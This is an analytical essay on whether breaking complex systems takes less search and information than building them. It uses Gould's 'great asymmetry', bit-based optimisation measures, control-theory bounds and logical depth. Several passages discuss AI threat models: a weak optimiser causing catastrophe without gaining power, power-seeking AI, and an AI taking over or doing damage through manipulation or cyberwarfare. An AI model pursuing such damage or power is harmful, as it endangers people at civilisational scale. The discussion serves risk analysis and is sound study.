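# Whether damaging complex systems takes less optimisation than building them

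## The claim that destruction is easier than construction

Complex things usually take much longer to build than to destroy. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called this "the great asymmetry" in a 1998 *Science* essay of that name, and applied it to nearly every complex system, from species to cities. People often add a stronger claim, that breaking a complex system also takes less searching and less knowledge than making one. If the stronger claim is right, a process with very little intelligence behind it might do enormous harm without first acquiring money, weapons or influence. This matters to the current dispute over whether only a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger everyone.

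### What Gould compared

Gould's example is the execution of the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, whom the revolutionary authorities in Paris guillotined on 8 May 1794 for his past work as a tax collector. His friend, the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, said that the executioners had needed only a moment to cut off that head and that France might not see another like it for a century. According to Peumery, who gives the French wording in the medical-history journal *Vesalius*, Lagrange had watched the execution and said this to the astronomer Delambre the next day.

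Gould extends the remark from one man to complex systems in general. He reasons that such systems can arise only through a sequence of laborious steps, while destroying them may take a minute fraction of the time. Fire destroyed a thousand years of knowledge in the library of Alexandria in a day. The moa, a flightless bird of New Zealand, evolved over millions of years, and the last one died in a moment. He thinks the same holds for societies, where one assassin's shot can start a war and one murder can undo years of trust among thousands of people.

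Gould used the asymmetry to defend science. Applied science has contributed to the worst destruction in history, but Gould denies that this makes science inherently corrupt. He suspects that a thousand years ago 20 men as bad as Hitler ruled over small groups of Europeans, and that they did comparatively little harm because they had only bows and battering rams. Science has since enabled equally malicious people to do more harm.

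Gould's comparisons are all between lengths of time, and they depend a good deal on when the measurement starts. Killing the last moa took a moment, but the extinction of the moas also required all the earlier deaths. The guillotine killed Lavoisier in an instant, but his execution depended on a revolution, a tribunal and a machine that, as Gould recounts, the National Assembly had commissioned to speed up its executions. Time is also a poor guide to how much knowledge a thing contains. A stalagmite can take thousands of years to grow without anything trying out alternatives and rejecting the bad ones.

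### Time, effort and information

A demolition can take little time and still require a lot of information. On 12 April 2026 contractors brought down the former Mandarin Oriental, a 23-storey hotel in Miami. The implosion lasted 12 seconds, according to *Mandarin Oriental Miami Hotel Implosion* by Thornton Tomasetti, the engineering firm that reviewed the plan. The planning took nearly two years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A 23-story hotel in exclusive Miami locale vanishes in seconds with implosion* (2026). The contractor had to work out which parts of the frame to weaken, where to put the charges and in what order to fire them. The reviewers then went through the drawings, built a computer model of the weakened frame, checked that it would withstand the wind until the demolition, and simulated the collapse to predict where the building would settle.

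Effort is a third quantity, and it doesn't track either of the other two. WHYY's *Mixing explosives with gravity* reports that gravity does "99.9 percent" of the work in an implosion. At the Queen Lane tower, the crew used less than a pound of explosives at each of roughly 426 places. The skill went into choosing the columns and the sequence, which set the timing and direction of the fall. Long preparation can be mostly labour and require very little thought about how buildings fall. Pennsylvania DEP, the state's environmental agency, describes a 14-second implosion whose preparation began the year before, with workers spending months stripping out furniture, doors, light fittings and ceiling tiles.

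Most of the modelling for the Miami hotel demolition served to protect other people's property. Residential towers, a seawall and the bay surrounded the site, and Thornton Tomasetti say that the main risk in an urban implosion is to the neighbours. A crew that did not care where the tower landed could have managed with much less information, so the case does not show that knocking down a hotel takes a great deal of it. It does show that the speed of a collapse does not indicate how much information went into causing it. Conversely, rust can take decades to bring down a bridge, and that process uses no information about bridges.

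So Gould may be entirely right about time while the stronger claim remains open. That claim needs its own terms.

### The basic terms

*Search* is trying out options, in the world or in thought, and keeping some of them. *Information* is whatever allows a process to rule out options without trying them. One can replace the other. A thief facing a safe with a six-digit code can try up to a million codes, or find the code on a slip of paper in the desk and try one. In *Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposes measuring in bits how small a target a process can hit. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

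An *optimiser* is any process that makes outcomes of some kind more likely than they would be without it. Outcomes that would have happened anyway do not count as optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the comparison explicit with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action.

This definition doesn't require an optimiser to think. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint wanted a single concept that would cover both a computer program solving a problem and a team of people building a house. He defined an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points towards a small set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. His definition is narrower because the target must be small, which matters for destruction. A machine that reduces any building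 to rubble is an optimiser in the broad sense, because it makes rubble more likely. But rubble comes in so many forms that it is hardly a small target.

A *low-capability optimiser* can search few options, learns little about its surroundings and does not plan far ahead. Four examples give the range:

- Natural selection, over a limited number of generations, keeps whichever chance mutations happen to help and never looks ahead.
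- A testing program feeds random input to another program and records which inputs make it crash.
- A simple trading program sells whenever a price drops below a set line, with no model of what its own selling does to the price.
- A weak AI agent is a language model that can issue commands to a computer and read the results, but that takes the first plausible option and loses the thread after a few steps.

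Natural selection doesn't fit neatly on this list. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards because human engineers get their results with vastly less time and material, but he also points out that no engineer can yet build a butterfly. Given a few billion years, a process with no foresight produced butterflies and rabbits. "Low-capability" therefore has to describe what a process can do within a limited run, and any claim about it should state the length of that run.

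The trading program may help to crash a market, even though its rule does not select for a crash. A claim about what weak optimisers can cause therefore has to cover both the harm they steer towards and the harm they cause as a by-product of steering towards something else.

A system's *function* is what it must do to count as working, with a stated threshold, and *damage* is a change that takes its function below that threshold. Yudkowsky imagines mixing up the parts of a Toyota Corolla's air conditioner. Nearly every result is still recognisably a car, but the air conditioning no longer works. Almost every mixing therefore damages the car if its function includes keeping the cabin cool, but not if its function is only to carry four people along a road. Two people can agree on every fact about the car and still disagree about how easy it was to damage, because they have different thresholds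 in mind.

*Power* is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Someone who can start a forest fire with a match can bring about one very large outcome, but may be unable to get a job, win an election or put the fire out. In everyday speech, people tend to call anything with big effects powerful, which confuses the size of an effect with the range of possible outcomes.

A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of a civilisation, with human extinction as the extreme case. Writers set the threshold differently. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being across the globe and kill ten million people or more, which is a little over 0.1% of the people now alive. An event of that size would be among the worst in history, but civilisation could well survive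 it. Evidence that a weak optimiser could cause harm on that scale is therefore not yet evidence that it could end a civilisation.

### The argument in five steps

The argument starts from how few of the possible arrangements of a system's parts work. Yudkowsky puts the number of atoms in a Corolla at very roughly 10^29. If someone drew a random arrangement of those atoms in every Planck interval (about the shortest time that has any meaning in physics), many ages of the universe would pass before a wheeled wagon appeared, let alone an engine. He borrows his motto from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who observed that there are vastly more ways of being dead than of being alive. Biophysics starts from the same point. According to *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026), random collections of interacting parts typically do not function, so the proteins, gene networks and brains that exist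 today must have been selected from a much larger set of possible mechanisms.

From there the argument runs to catastrophe as follows. After each step comes what would have to be true for it to hold.

1. **Arrangements that do not work vastly outnumber those that do.** The working share must be tiny under a way of counting arrangements that suits the system in question.
2. **So changes chosen with little search or information usually cause damage.** The close neighbours of a working arrangement must mostly fail as well, because a change begins from something that works and alters only part of it.
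3. **Some such damage grows into catastrophe.** The world must contain arrangements that turn a small failure into a vast one, and defence and repair must sometimes come too late.
4. **Causing the catastrophe does not require gaining power first.** The optimiser must be able to set off the harm from the position it already occupies, before anyone stops it.
5. **So a low-capability optimiser can cause catastrophe.** The damage that is easy to cause must include some of the damage that grows, and finding it must take no more search than a weak optimiser has.

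The conclusion has a condition that is easy to overlook. Someone could accept the first four steps and still reject the fifth, arguing that most easy damage stays contained (a crashed program, a dead cell) and that the rare damage that spreads is hard to find. Because the conclusion uses the word "can", it would also be true if the chance of such an accident were one in a trillion, which is too low to affect anyone's decisions.

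The fourth step separates this argument from the more familiar case for worrying about AI. Carlsmith (2021) makes that case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, arguing that agents much more intelligent than people, with faulty objectives, would plausibly have reasons to seek power over humans. In the five-step argument, the harm could come from something that never seeks power and would not know how to use it.

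Sotala's position is between these two. In a summary of his chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he thinks that too much discussion of AI risk assumes a superintelligence that escapes and takes over the world. He suggests that an otherwise unremarkable system might do major damage if it were good enough at social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. The chapter holds that such abilities could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI to full superintelligence. It sets no fixed level at which a system becomes dangerous, because the skill needed to pose a major risk depends on the world's defences. If biological defences change, for example, the same biological attacker could be much more dangerous in one decade than in another.

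Sotala's plainest example involves no AI. Someone with authority over a nuclear state's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. That person already holds a great deal of power, so the example fits the fourth step only if one reads "gaining" strictly. Sotala also describes how an AI might reach a similar position without fighting for it, because its makers put it in charge of a corporation for profit or under pressure from competitors.

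Yudkowsky's car example illustrates the first step of the argument well, but he rejects the last step. In the same essay, he writes that an AI with only a very weak ability to steer the future towards what it prefers will not be able to do humanity much good or much harm. This seems at first to conflict with his motto. If there are so many ways of being dead, then death is an enormous target, which by his own measure takes hardly any steering to hit.

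The two statements are compatible if we distinguish the possible arrangements of matter from the actions available to a particular person. Almost all arrangements of a Corolla's atoms could be wrecks even if very few of the available actions lead to one. Nobody can rearrange the atoms at will. A driver can turn the wheel, a thief can cut the brake line, and a child can spill juice on the upholstery, but most of what they might do on a given day leaves the car running.

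## Measuring in bits how hard it is to build and to break

The argument's first step is that arrangements that don't work vastly outnumber those that do. Testing this requires a unit and a rule for what to count. Yudkowsky and a group of scientists studying RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) arrived at the same unit, the bit, but most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count.

### One formula from two fields

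Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from an optimiser's *preference ordering*, which ranks outcomes from worst to best. Take the outcome x that the optimiser achieved, add up the probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high, and convert the total to bits:

optimisation power of x = −log₂ P(an outcome that ranks at least as high as x)

The probabilities come from the baseline, which for Yudkowsky describes what would happen with no optimiser at work. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who gets the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the target covers a quarter of the outcomes, which is 2 bits, and each further bit halves the target.

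The biochemist Jack Szostak proposed *functional information* in 2003 as a measure for RNA molecules. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, applied it to any system whose parts can combine in a great many ways. Choose a function and a degree of it that counts as enough. If N is the number of possible configurations and M is the number that reach that degree, then:

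functional information = −log₂ (M / N)

If all N configurations do the job, the result is 0 bits. If only one does, the result is log₂ N bits, which is enough to single out any one configuration from the set.

The chapter's example is a ten-letter message that should bring the fire brigade to a house on the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. Its guess is that about 1,000 of the 26^10 possible strings would do it, including FIREONMAIN and MAPLENMAIN, which works out at 37 bits (the chapter prints 36). A misspelling such as FYRE might still get a response, though less reliably, so accepting less reliable messages lets in more strings and lowers the figure. Stricter requirements can take many more bits to meet. Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004), in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, found that an RNA structure that binds its target ten times as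 tightly takes about 10 more bits to specify, which makes it about a thousand times rarer.

Functional information has the same formula as optimisation power, with outcomes ranked by degree of function and every configuration treated as equally likely. Yudkowsky uses the formula to score what an optimiser did, whereas Hazen and colleagues use it to describe a whole set of configurations, whether or not anything has searched that set. *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft Matter Systems* (2026), which restates functional information for synthetic materials, stresses that the amount of functional information does not depend on how often the configurations occur in practice.

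We can measure the bits for breaking by reversing the ranking, so that the broken configurations are at the top. If a share F of all configurations works, building takes −log₂ F bits and breaking takes −log₂ (1 − F). Calculating either number exactly requires knowing how well every possible configuration functions. Hazen and colleagues admit that this is difficult for many real systems, but it is easier for an imaginary machine.

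### A machine with 100 parts

Suppose a machine has 100 parts with ten settings each, and that it runs in only one of the 10^100 possible arrangements. Finding that arrangement blind takes about 332 bits of optimisation. Breaking the machine takes about 0 bits, because changing any part's setting stops it. Many real systems take fewer bits to build. In simulations by Hazen and colleagues, about one random program in 1,000 could do at least one simple task, which corresponds to only 10 bits.

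Much of this result is arithmetic, so it supports the first step less strongly than it appears to. The working share and the broken share add up to 1, so they can't both be small. Whenever fewer than half of the arrangements work, breaking takes less than 1 bit and building takes more. The same would be true of any rare condition, useful or not. A saboteur who wanted one particular wreck, with every part on a setting chosen in advance, would also need 332 bits. The whole gap exists because only one arrangement here counts as "working" and all the others count as "broken".

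If the same 100 parts instead form 50 pairs, with each member able to do the other's job, the machine fails only when it loses both members of some pair. If an attacker removes two parts at random, the second has one chance in 99 of being the first's partner, so breaking the machine takes 6.6 bits. Destroying one named pair, such as the pair that works the brakes, takes 12.3 bits, because only one of the 4,950 possible choices of two parts will do. The extra 5.6 bits come from singling out one pair from 50.

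The number of bits needed to break the machine depends on how much redundancy it has, how narrowly someone specifies the damage, and how many attempts the attacker gets. The 6.6-bit figure applies to exactly two removals. If an attacker keeps removing parts at random, the chance of stopping the machine despite its paired backups is slightly better than even after 12 removals and about 91% after 20.

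Backups also narrow the gap between building and breaking by making a running machine easier to find. If a part with a wrong setting counts as lost, each pair works in 19 of its 100 joint settings. Finding a running arrangement then takes about 120 bits instead of 332, although finding one with every backup working still takes 332.

None of these figures for building depends on where the working arrangements lie relative to one another. The paired machine has about 10^64 working arrangements, and many are neighbours, meaning that resetting one part turns one into another. In principle, a designer could scatter 10^64 working arrangements so that no two differed in only one part. Finding one blind would still take 120 bits, but any single reset would then break the machine. A large figure for building therefore does not establish the second step of the argument, that poorly informed changes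 usually cause damage, because that step is about neighbours.

One could define function to include resistance to change. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) does this for sand dunes, defining the degree of function as the weakest disturbance that would break up the dune pattern. The count then picks out robust configurations, but only because the definition of function includes robustness.

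We also can't safely infer from a system's fragility that it took a long search to build. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, discuss the NK model, a standard model of evolution that lets researchers set how strongly the sites of a genome affect one another. Suppose a genome of 5,000,000 sites starts out random, and selection keeps each single-site change that improves it until no such change can. If all the sites interact, this takes only about 17 changes, after which a change at any site makes the organism less fit. Some biologists estimate the information in a genome by counting two bits for each site that is vulnerable in this way. Their method would attribute 10,000,000 bits to selection here, even though selection has left almost the entire genome random. If no sites interact, selection has to change about three-quarters of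 them before it stops, and the resulting genome is just as vulnerable to any single change.

A slightly less fit organism may still be well above the threshold for working, so lower fitness is not the same as damage. But the model shows that a system may have taken very little search to find, even if every small change makes it worse.

### What to count as the baseline

The main objection to all these numbers is that they depend on the baseline, which the formula doesn't specify. The original machine, without backups, has very different figures under three plausible baselines.

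| Baseline | Bits to end with a working machine | Bits to end with a broken machine |
|---|---|---|
| All arrangements equally likely | 332 | 0 |
| One random reset of one part | 9.8, starting with one part wrong | 0, starting with every part right |
| The expected future, in which mechanics keep the machine running with 99.9% probability | about 0 | 10 |

**All possible states.** A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the score seems to depend more on the size of the problem space than on anything else. For example, adding ten useless settings to each part of the machine raises the score for building it from 332 bits to 432, although anyone who knows the right settings would still set it exactly as before.

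Heat distorts the count far more. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum that hosted most of this debate, pointed out that an action can score as very powerful just because thermodynamics plays a part in its results. This happens if the baseline gives equal weight to every microstate, meaning every exact state of a system's molecules. Liquid water has so many more microstates than ice that freezing one gram of it counts as roughly 10^23 bits. By that measure, an ordinary freezer scores higher than any engineer. The commenter suggested measuring each optimiser against the typical output of a slightly simpler one, and that one against something simpler still. A freezer would then presumably score no higher than a cold night that froze the same water.

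The forum thread *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) ran into the same problem while discussing destruction. One participant proposed that an asteroid strike is dangerous because it could greatly increase entropy (roughly, disorder) on Earth, while a powerful optimiser is dangerous because it could greatly decrease entropy. Someone objected that an optimiser might be trying to increase entropy. Another comment was that "you could be very good at creating entropy without being very smart". That is close to the claim about weak optimisers, but if the baseline counts microstates, most ways of creating disorder score about zero by construction, so the low score isn't evidence for the claim.

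A blind actor, meaning someone with no idea how the machine works, chooses from a limited set of actions rather than from all the machine's possible states. There are 900 ways to change the machine by resetting a single part. If the machine is running, all 900 break it. If one part is already wrong, exactly one of the 900 fixes it, so a blind repair takes 9.8 bits. Repair is still harder than damage, but the difference is far smaller than 332 bits. It grows as the damage accumulates. After random resets of ten different parts, a blind repairer who may also reset ten parts needs about 76 bits.

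The gap between building and breaking shrinks again if the actor has many options that don't touch the machine. If only one action in 1,000 moves a part, breaking the machine takes about 10 bits. The driver of the Corolla is in much the same position.

A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a good reason for counting actions rather than states. Imagine two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. If we count states, pressing the first button takes far more optimisation power, but both are equally easy to press, as a button that destroyed a city would be. The commenter adds that tacos are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so much of the difficulty depends on the surroundings.

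Yudkowsky's post describes a similar case, in which a single switch will decide whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the good position takes one bit of optimisation. Yudkowsky uses the example to make a point about entropy, but it also applies to destruction, because forcing the switch into the bad position takes one bit too. Both outcomes take so little optimisation because whoever connected the switch to the world's fate had already done the difficult part.

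If the baseline is the expected future without the agent, then for most systems that people depend on, it includes other people maintaining them. If mechanics look after the machine so well that it has a 99.9% chance of running at the end of the year, a saboteur who ensures it is broken by then has brought about a one-in-a-thousand outcome, worth about 10 bits. Someone who ensures it is running has changed almost nothing, so destruction takes more bits than preservation here. Similarly, if a civilisation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing this year (an invented figure), bringing about its collapse would be worth about 13 bits.

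People can disagree about whether the baseline should include the mechanics. Yudkowsky asks how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimisation processes around. Taken strictly, that rules out the mechanics as well as the saboteur. If a machine without mechanics sooner or later goes out of adjustment, the number of bits needed to break it is again close to zero. Removing only the saboteur gives the 10 bits. It isn't always clear how to remove one agent and leave the rest of the world as it was, because other people would have acted differently in the agent's absence. The commenter with the tacos concludes that finding the right default is "the entire problem, basically".

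Of the three, counting actions seems best for judging what a weak optimiser can do, since it at least starts from things that such an optimiser could try. The expected future is useful instead for measuring how far somebody has pushed events off course. A saboteur might score those 10 bits through careful planning or by accident, such as by tripping over a cable.

### Improbable outcomes and difficult searches

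Even with the baseline settled, an improbable outcome is not always hard to reach. If each part of the original machine clicks when it reaches the right setting, someone can set the parts one at a time, with at most ten tries for each, and finish within 1,000 tries. Without the clicks, a blind search could take up to 10^100 tries. Counting states gives 332 bits in both cases.

A participant in *How to measure optimisation power* made this objection with two computing problems. In the first, a program receives the numbers x and z and must find y such that x + y = z, which takes a single subtraction. In the second, it receives a logical formula and must find values for the variables that make the formula true, and nobody knows an efficient method that always works. One can set up the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. A pocket calculator then scores as high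 on the first problem as a system that has solved a major open problem in computer science by finding an efficient method for the second.

Another participant objected that exhaustive search, which tries everything, would get the highest possible score because the definition sets no time limit. The reply was that the score measures what a system actually achieves. If someone will smash an AI within a year unless it produces something, and the AI spends the year on an exhaustive search, it scores zero. This is a fair reply for a particular system with its own hardware and deadline, but it doesn't help to compare two methods of search.

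Yudkowsky accepts that the number of bits is separate from the effort a search takes. A commenter had argued that climbing the only hill in a landscape takes less power than finding the highest of many peaks, even if a random choice would be equally unlikely to land on either summit. Yudkowsky replied that he was only adding up probabilities, and that one kind of search can get stuck where another succeeds immediately.

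For destruction, low scores are more informative than high ones. Random actions produce an outcome worth b bits about once in 2^b tries, so an optimiser that can make that many tries needs no intelligence. In the machine with backups, removing two parts at random takes about 99 attempts to destroy some pair and about 4,950 to destroy the brakes. This assumes that somebody restores the machine after each failed attempt and nobody stops the attacker, which is generous. A high score guarantees much less safety than it seems to. If a disaster requires 40 switches to be in exactly the right positions, a blind guess has about one chance in a trillion. But if a light comes on whenever a switch is right, the attacker can set the switches one at a time and needs at most 40 flips.

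Breaking things may also take more information than it seems to. Yudkowsky observes that a solution obvious to a person may hardly seem like an achievement, though a chimpanzee or a snail would find it very hard. For example, a person who stops a machine by pulling out its plug is using knowledge of what a plug is for. A snail on the same workbench, without that knowledge, could crawl about for a long time without stopping the machine.

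### Attempts to repair the measure

Optimisation power uses only the ranking of outcomes and ignores how much better one is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that getting the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. The natural remedy is to replace the ranking with a *utility*, a number for how good each outcome is, but the scale of these numbers is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change what an agent should choose, so it should not change the score.

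*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome upwards. The score then depends on what share of the expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But it also depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. Adding a terrible enough imaginary outcome makes the differences between the real ones negligible, so the score again depends only on their ranking. A second candidate, based on a result by John Wentworth, is equivalent to utility, so doubling the utility scale doubles the number of bits.

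In August 2023 a sequel to that post set out six formal requirements for the score. It should vary continuously with the probabilities and utilities. It should ignore both the unit and the zero point of the utility scale. It should be zero if an action leaves expected utility unchanged, and higher for an action with higher expected utility. The score for tossing a coin between two actions should be the average of their scores. The sequel proves that only one kind of measure meets these requirements, which is expected utility itself with a unit and zero point fixed by some rule. The six are therefore not strictly incompatible, but the proof makes it unlikely that any measure can also meet an informal seventh requirement, that it be interesting and add something to expected utility.

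Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six, and one of those failures is a problem for analysing disasters. Suppose there are three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle one for certain scores 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the best and the worst scores 0.79 bits on average, although its expected utility is 2 rather than 3. An optimiser can therefore raise its score by accepting an even chance of the worst outcome.

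The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the rule about coin tosses. In his version, the score is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would achieve a result at least as good. He measures the change in bits using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To handle harm, the sequel adds a negative score, whose size is the smallest change that would bring expected utility back to its starting level. This is an attractive way to think about damage because it measures a loss by what it would take to undo it. In the example of the machine with the mechanics, a saboteur who makes failure certain scores minus 10 bits from the owner's point of view. The 10 comes from the 99.9% chance that the machine would otherwise have been running, so someone still has to choose the baseline before calculating the score.

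## Why keeping order needs information and losing it does not

Counting arrangements gave figures that depended heavily on the baseline, and part of the gap between building and breaking was just arithmetic. Control theory, the study of how one device steers another, supports the argument's first step more firmly. Its results set a minimum on how much a controller must observe to keep a system within a narrow range of states. If working arrangements are rare, keeping a system among them requires at least that much observation, though the results don't prove that they are rare.

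### Acting blind and acting on what a sensor shows

*Entropy* measures uncertainty about which state a system is in. If each state x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A tossed coin under a cup has an entropy of 1 bit. The machine with 100 parts and ten settings for each has 332 bits if every arrangement is equally likely, and 0 bits if its owner knows every setting.

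In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared two ways of lowering a system's entropy. *Open-loop* control acts blind, as a hand brake does. *Closed-loop* control chooses its action according to what a sensor shows. Their theorem limits how much better closed-loop control can do:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

ΔH_closed is the entropy that a closed-loop controller removes, and ΔH_open is the most that a controller could remove with the same actions without observing the system. I(X;C) is the *mutual information* between the system's state X and the controller's state C, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each bit that the controller observes therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy. The theorem is related to the cybernetician Ross Ashby's older law of requisite variety, which concerns how many different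 responses a regulator needs.

Touchette and Lloyd's example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. Suppose both states are equally likely and the controller should produce a 0. Without a sensor, it cannot reduce the uncertainty, which stays at 1 bit because flipping only swaps the two possibilities. With a perfect sensor, it flips every 1, leaves every 0, and always ends with a 0. It has observed 1 bit of information and removed 1 bit of uncertainty, the most that the theorem allows. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the final state is also wrong 10% of the time. The sensor then supplies 0.53 bits of information, and the controller removes the same amount of uncertainty.

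A controller can create uncertainty without a sensor. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to flip a bit, 0 and 1 end up equally likely, whatever the bit was before.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) gives a simpler proof. It treats a closed-loop controller as a set of blind controllers, one for each sensor reading. A reading leaves some uncertainty about the state, and the blind action that follows can remove at most ΔH_open of it. This proof required changing the theorem so that ΔH_open is the largest reduction that blind action could achieve from any starting probabilities, not just from the actual ones.

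One bit of observation can remove more than one extra bit of uncertainty, despite the slogan "one bit for one bit". Suppose a dial is equally likely to be at any of four positions, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. One lever moves the dial from 2 to 1 and has no effect at the other positions. Another lever moves it from 3 or 4 to 1, but also from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. Pulling either lever blind removes half a bit. A sensor that shows only whether the dial is in the lower or upper half supplies 1 bit, and someone who uses it to choose the lever always brings the dial to 1, which removes all 2 bits. That is 1.5 bits more than blind action removes from the same start. The corrected theorem still holds, because the first lever, pulled blind, removes a full bit from a dial that is equally likely to be at 1 or 2.

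The theorem also means that the earlier figures for building give the amount a repairer must observe. With its backups, the machine runs in about 10^64 of its 10^100 arrangements. Suppose all 10^100 are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 332 bits, and a repairer's actions can exchange arrangements but never merge two into one. Such actions can't lower the entropy unless the repairer observes the machine's state. A machine that is certain to run has an entropy of at most 212 bits, so the repairer must remove at least 120 bits, and must observe at least 120 bits about the machine's present state to do it. If the machine is running, a saboteur can almost certainly stop it by turning every part one setting further, without looking at any of them.

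Chaotic systems constantly generate new uncertainty because small differences between starting states grow quickly. If uncertainty doubles at every step under every available action, a controller must observe at least 1 bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd ran a controller on the logistic map, a simple equation that behaves chaotically. The controller held the value near a chosen point from step 50 to step 150, and the irregular swings returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

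### What it takes to hold a system steady

Upkeep is usually continuous, so the information it needs is measured as a rate. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, prove that holding a system in a steady state needs information at least as fast as the system's entropy would grow if control stopped.

In a steady state entropy stays constant, so the controller has to remove as much entropy as the system adds by itself. Each control action in the model shifts the state by some amount. A shift that doesn't depend on the current state leaves the uncertainty unchanged, so the controller can lower entropy only by making the shift depend on the state, which requires information about it.

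Their simplest case is a noisy bit that flips by itself at rate γ. If the controller is to keep it at the right value for a share ρ of the time, then:

information rate ≥ (2ρ − 1) γ ln(ρ / (1 − ρ))

The first part of the formula, (2ρ − 1)γ, is the net rate at which flips would turn right values wrong without control. Right values turn wrong at rate ργ, and wrong values turn right at rate (1 − ρ)γ. The logarithm converts that net loss into entropy. Because it is a natural logarithm, the result is in *nats*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

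With γ = 1, holding the right value 90% of the time takes at least 1.76 nats of information per unit of time, and holding it 99% of the time takes at least 4.50. Holding it 50% of the time takes none, because unaided flipping already produces that result. The controller that reaches 90% with the least information corrects wrong values at a rate of 9 but also, by design, makes right ones wrong at a rate of 1/9, which amounts to running the natural flipping backwards. A controller that reaches 90% without making any right values wrong needs more information.

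The formula gives the same answer for 10% as for 90%, so a saboteur who wants the bit to be wrong 90% of the time needs as much information as someone who wants it right that often. A saboteur needs no information only if it is enough to make the bit useless, so that it is right half the time.

The bound is also proportional to γ, so the asymmetry is small for durable things. If control of the bit stops when 90% of its values are right, that share falls to 60% in 0.69 units of time. For a bit that flips once a century on average, that is 69 years, and holding it at 90% would have taken 1.76 nats per century. Even continuous control can require little information. Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that bacteria use about a hundredth of a bit per second to steer along chemical gradients.

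The clearest example of disorder that needs no information is in the paper's supplementary material. A microscopic particle sits in a trap that pulls it towards the centre while heat jostles it. Left alone, its position has a variance of 1 in the paper's units. Holding the variance down to 0.2 takes at least 4 nats of information per unit of time. Raising it to 5 takes none, because the best controller shakes the particle harder regardless of where it is. This result is for one simple model.

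### Structure that takes time to compute

Gould originally compared lengths of time, which also have a formal counterpart. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett introduced *logical depth*, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible. His *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) explains that an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be at least s bits shorter. Any quicker explanation of the object therefore contains at least s bits of unnecessary assumptions.

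A long row of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow because, although it has no description much shorter than itself, a computer can copy it out immediately. Deep objects contain evidence of a long history, and Bennett's examples include the human body and the digits of π. Old objects are not always deep. The sun's turbulent gas, for example, soon wipes out most details of its past, such as where particular sunspots were, whereas solid rock can preserve such details.

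Depth, as Bennett defines it, obeys a *slow growth law*. According to the summary of his 1988 paper in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), no deterministic process can quickly turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a random process has little chance of doing so. In Bennett's example, the second law of thermodynamics would allow a flask of sterile nutrient solution to turn into a culture of bacteria by itself, but the slow growth law makes this extremely unlikely over a short time. Bennett explains that defining depth with two parameters, d and s, lets him prove the law. His version of depth cannot be computed in general, so *Feasible Depth* defines two versions for more limited kinds of computation and proves a slow growth law for each. It notes that some other versions do not obey one.

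Nothing similar protects depth once it exists, since a computer can quickly overwrite a deep string with zeros. But this supports Gould's claim about time more than the stronger claim about search and knowledge, because a program can calculate the digits of π for a thousand years without trying a single alternative.

The law also applies less to rebuilding than to building for the first time. In Bennett's example, adding one bacterium to the flask supplies nearly all of the eventual culture's depth, and the bacterium then multiplies by copying itself. A deep object can therefore be restored quickly if a copy or a seed of it survives.

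Depth also doesn't measure whether a thing works. Bennett notes that noise weakens the evidence for an object's depth but barely changes the depth itself. He also notes that a single DNA molecule still carries signs of life's long history. A body shortly after death should therefore be about as deep as it was in life, even though it no longer works.

### Why entropy and damage differ

Entropy has a similar problem, because damage doesn't always raise it. If the saboteur turns every part of the machine one setting further, the machine stops, but the entropy stays the same because no two possible arrangements become the same one. Turning every part to its first setting also breaks the machine, but it lowers the entropy to zero because the machine's exact state is then known. Overwriting a disk with zeros destroys the files in the same way. Physical entropy can fall during damage too, as the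 water's does when it freezes and bursts a pipe.

Entropy can also rise without doing harm. The machine with backups can have 212 bits of entropy and still be certain to run, as long as the only uncertainty is which working arrangement it is in. More uncertainty damages a system only if it puts enough probability on arrangements that don't work.

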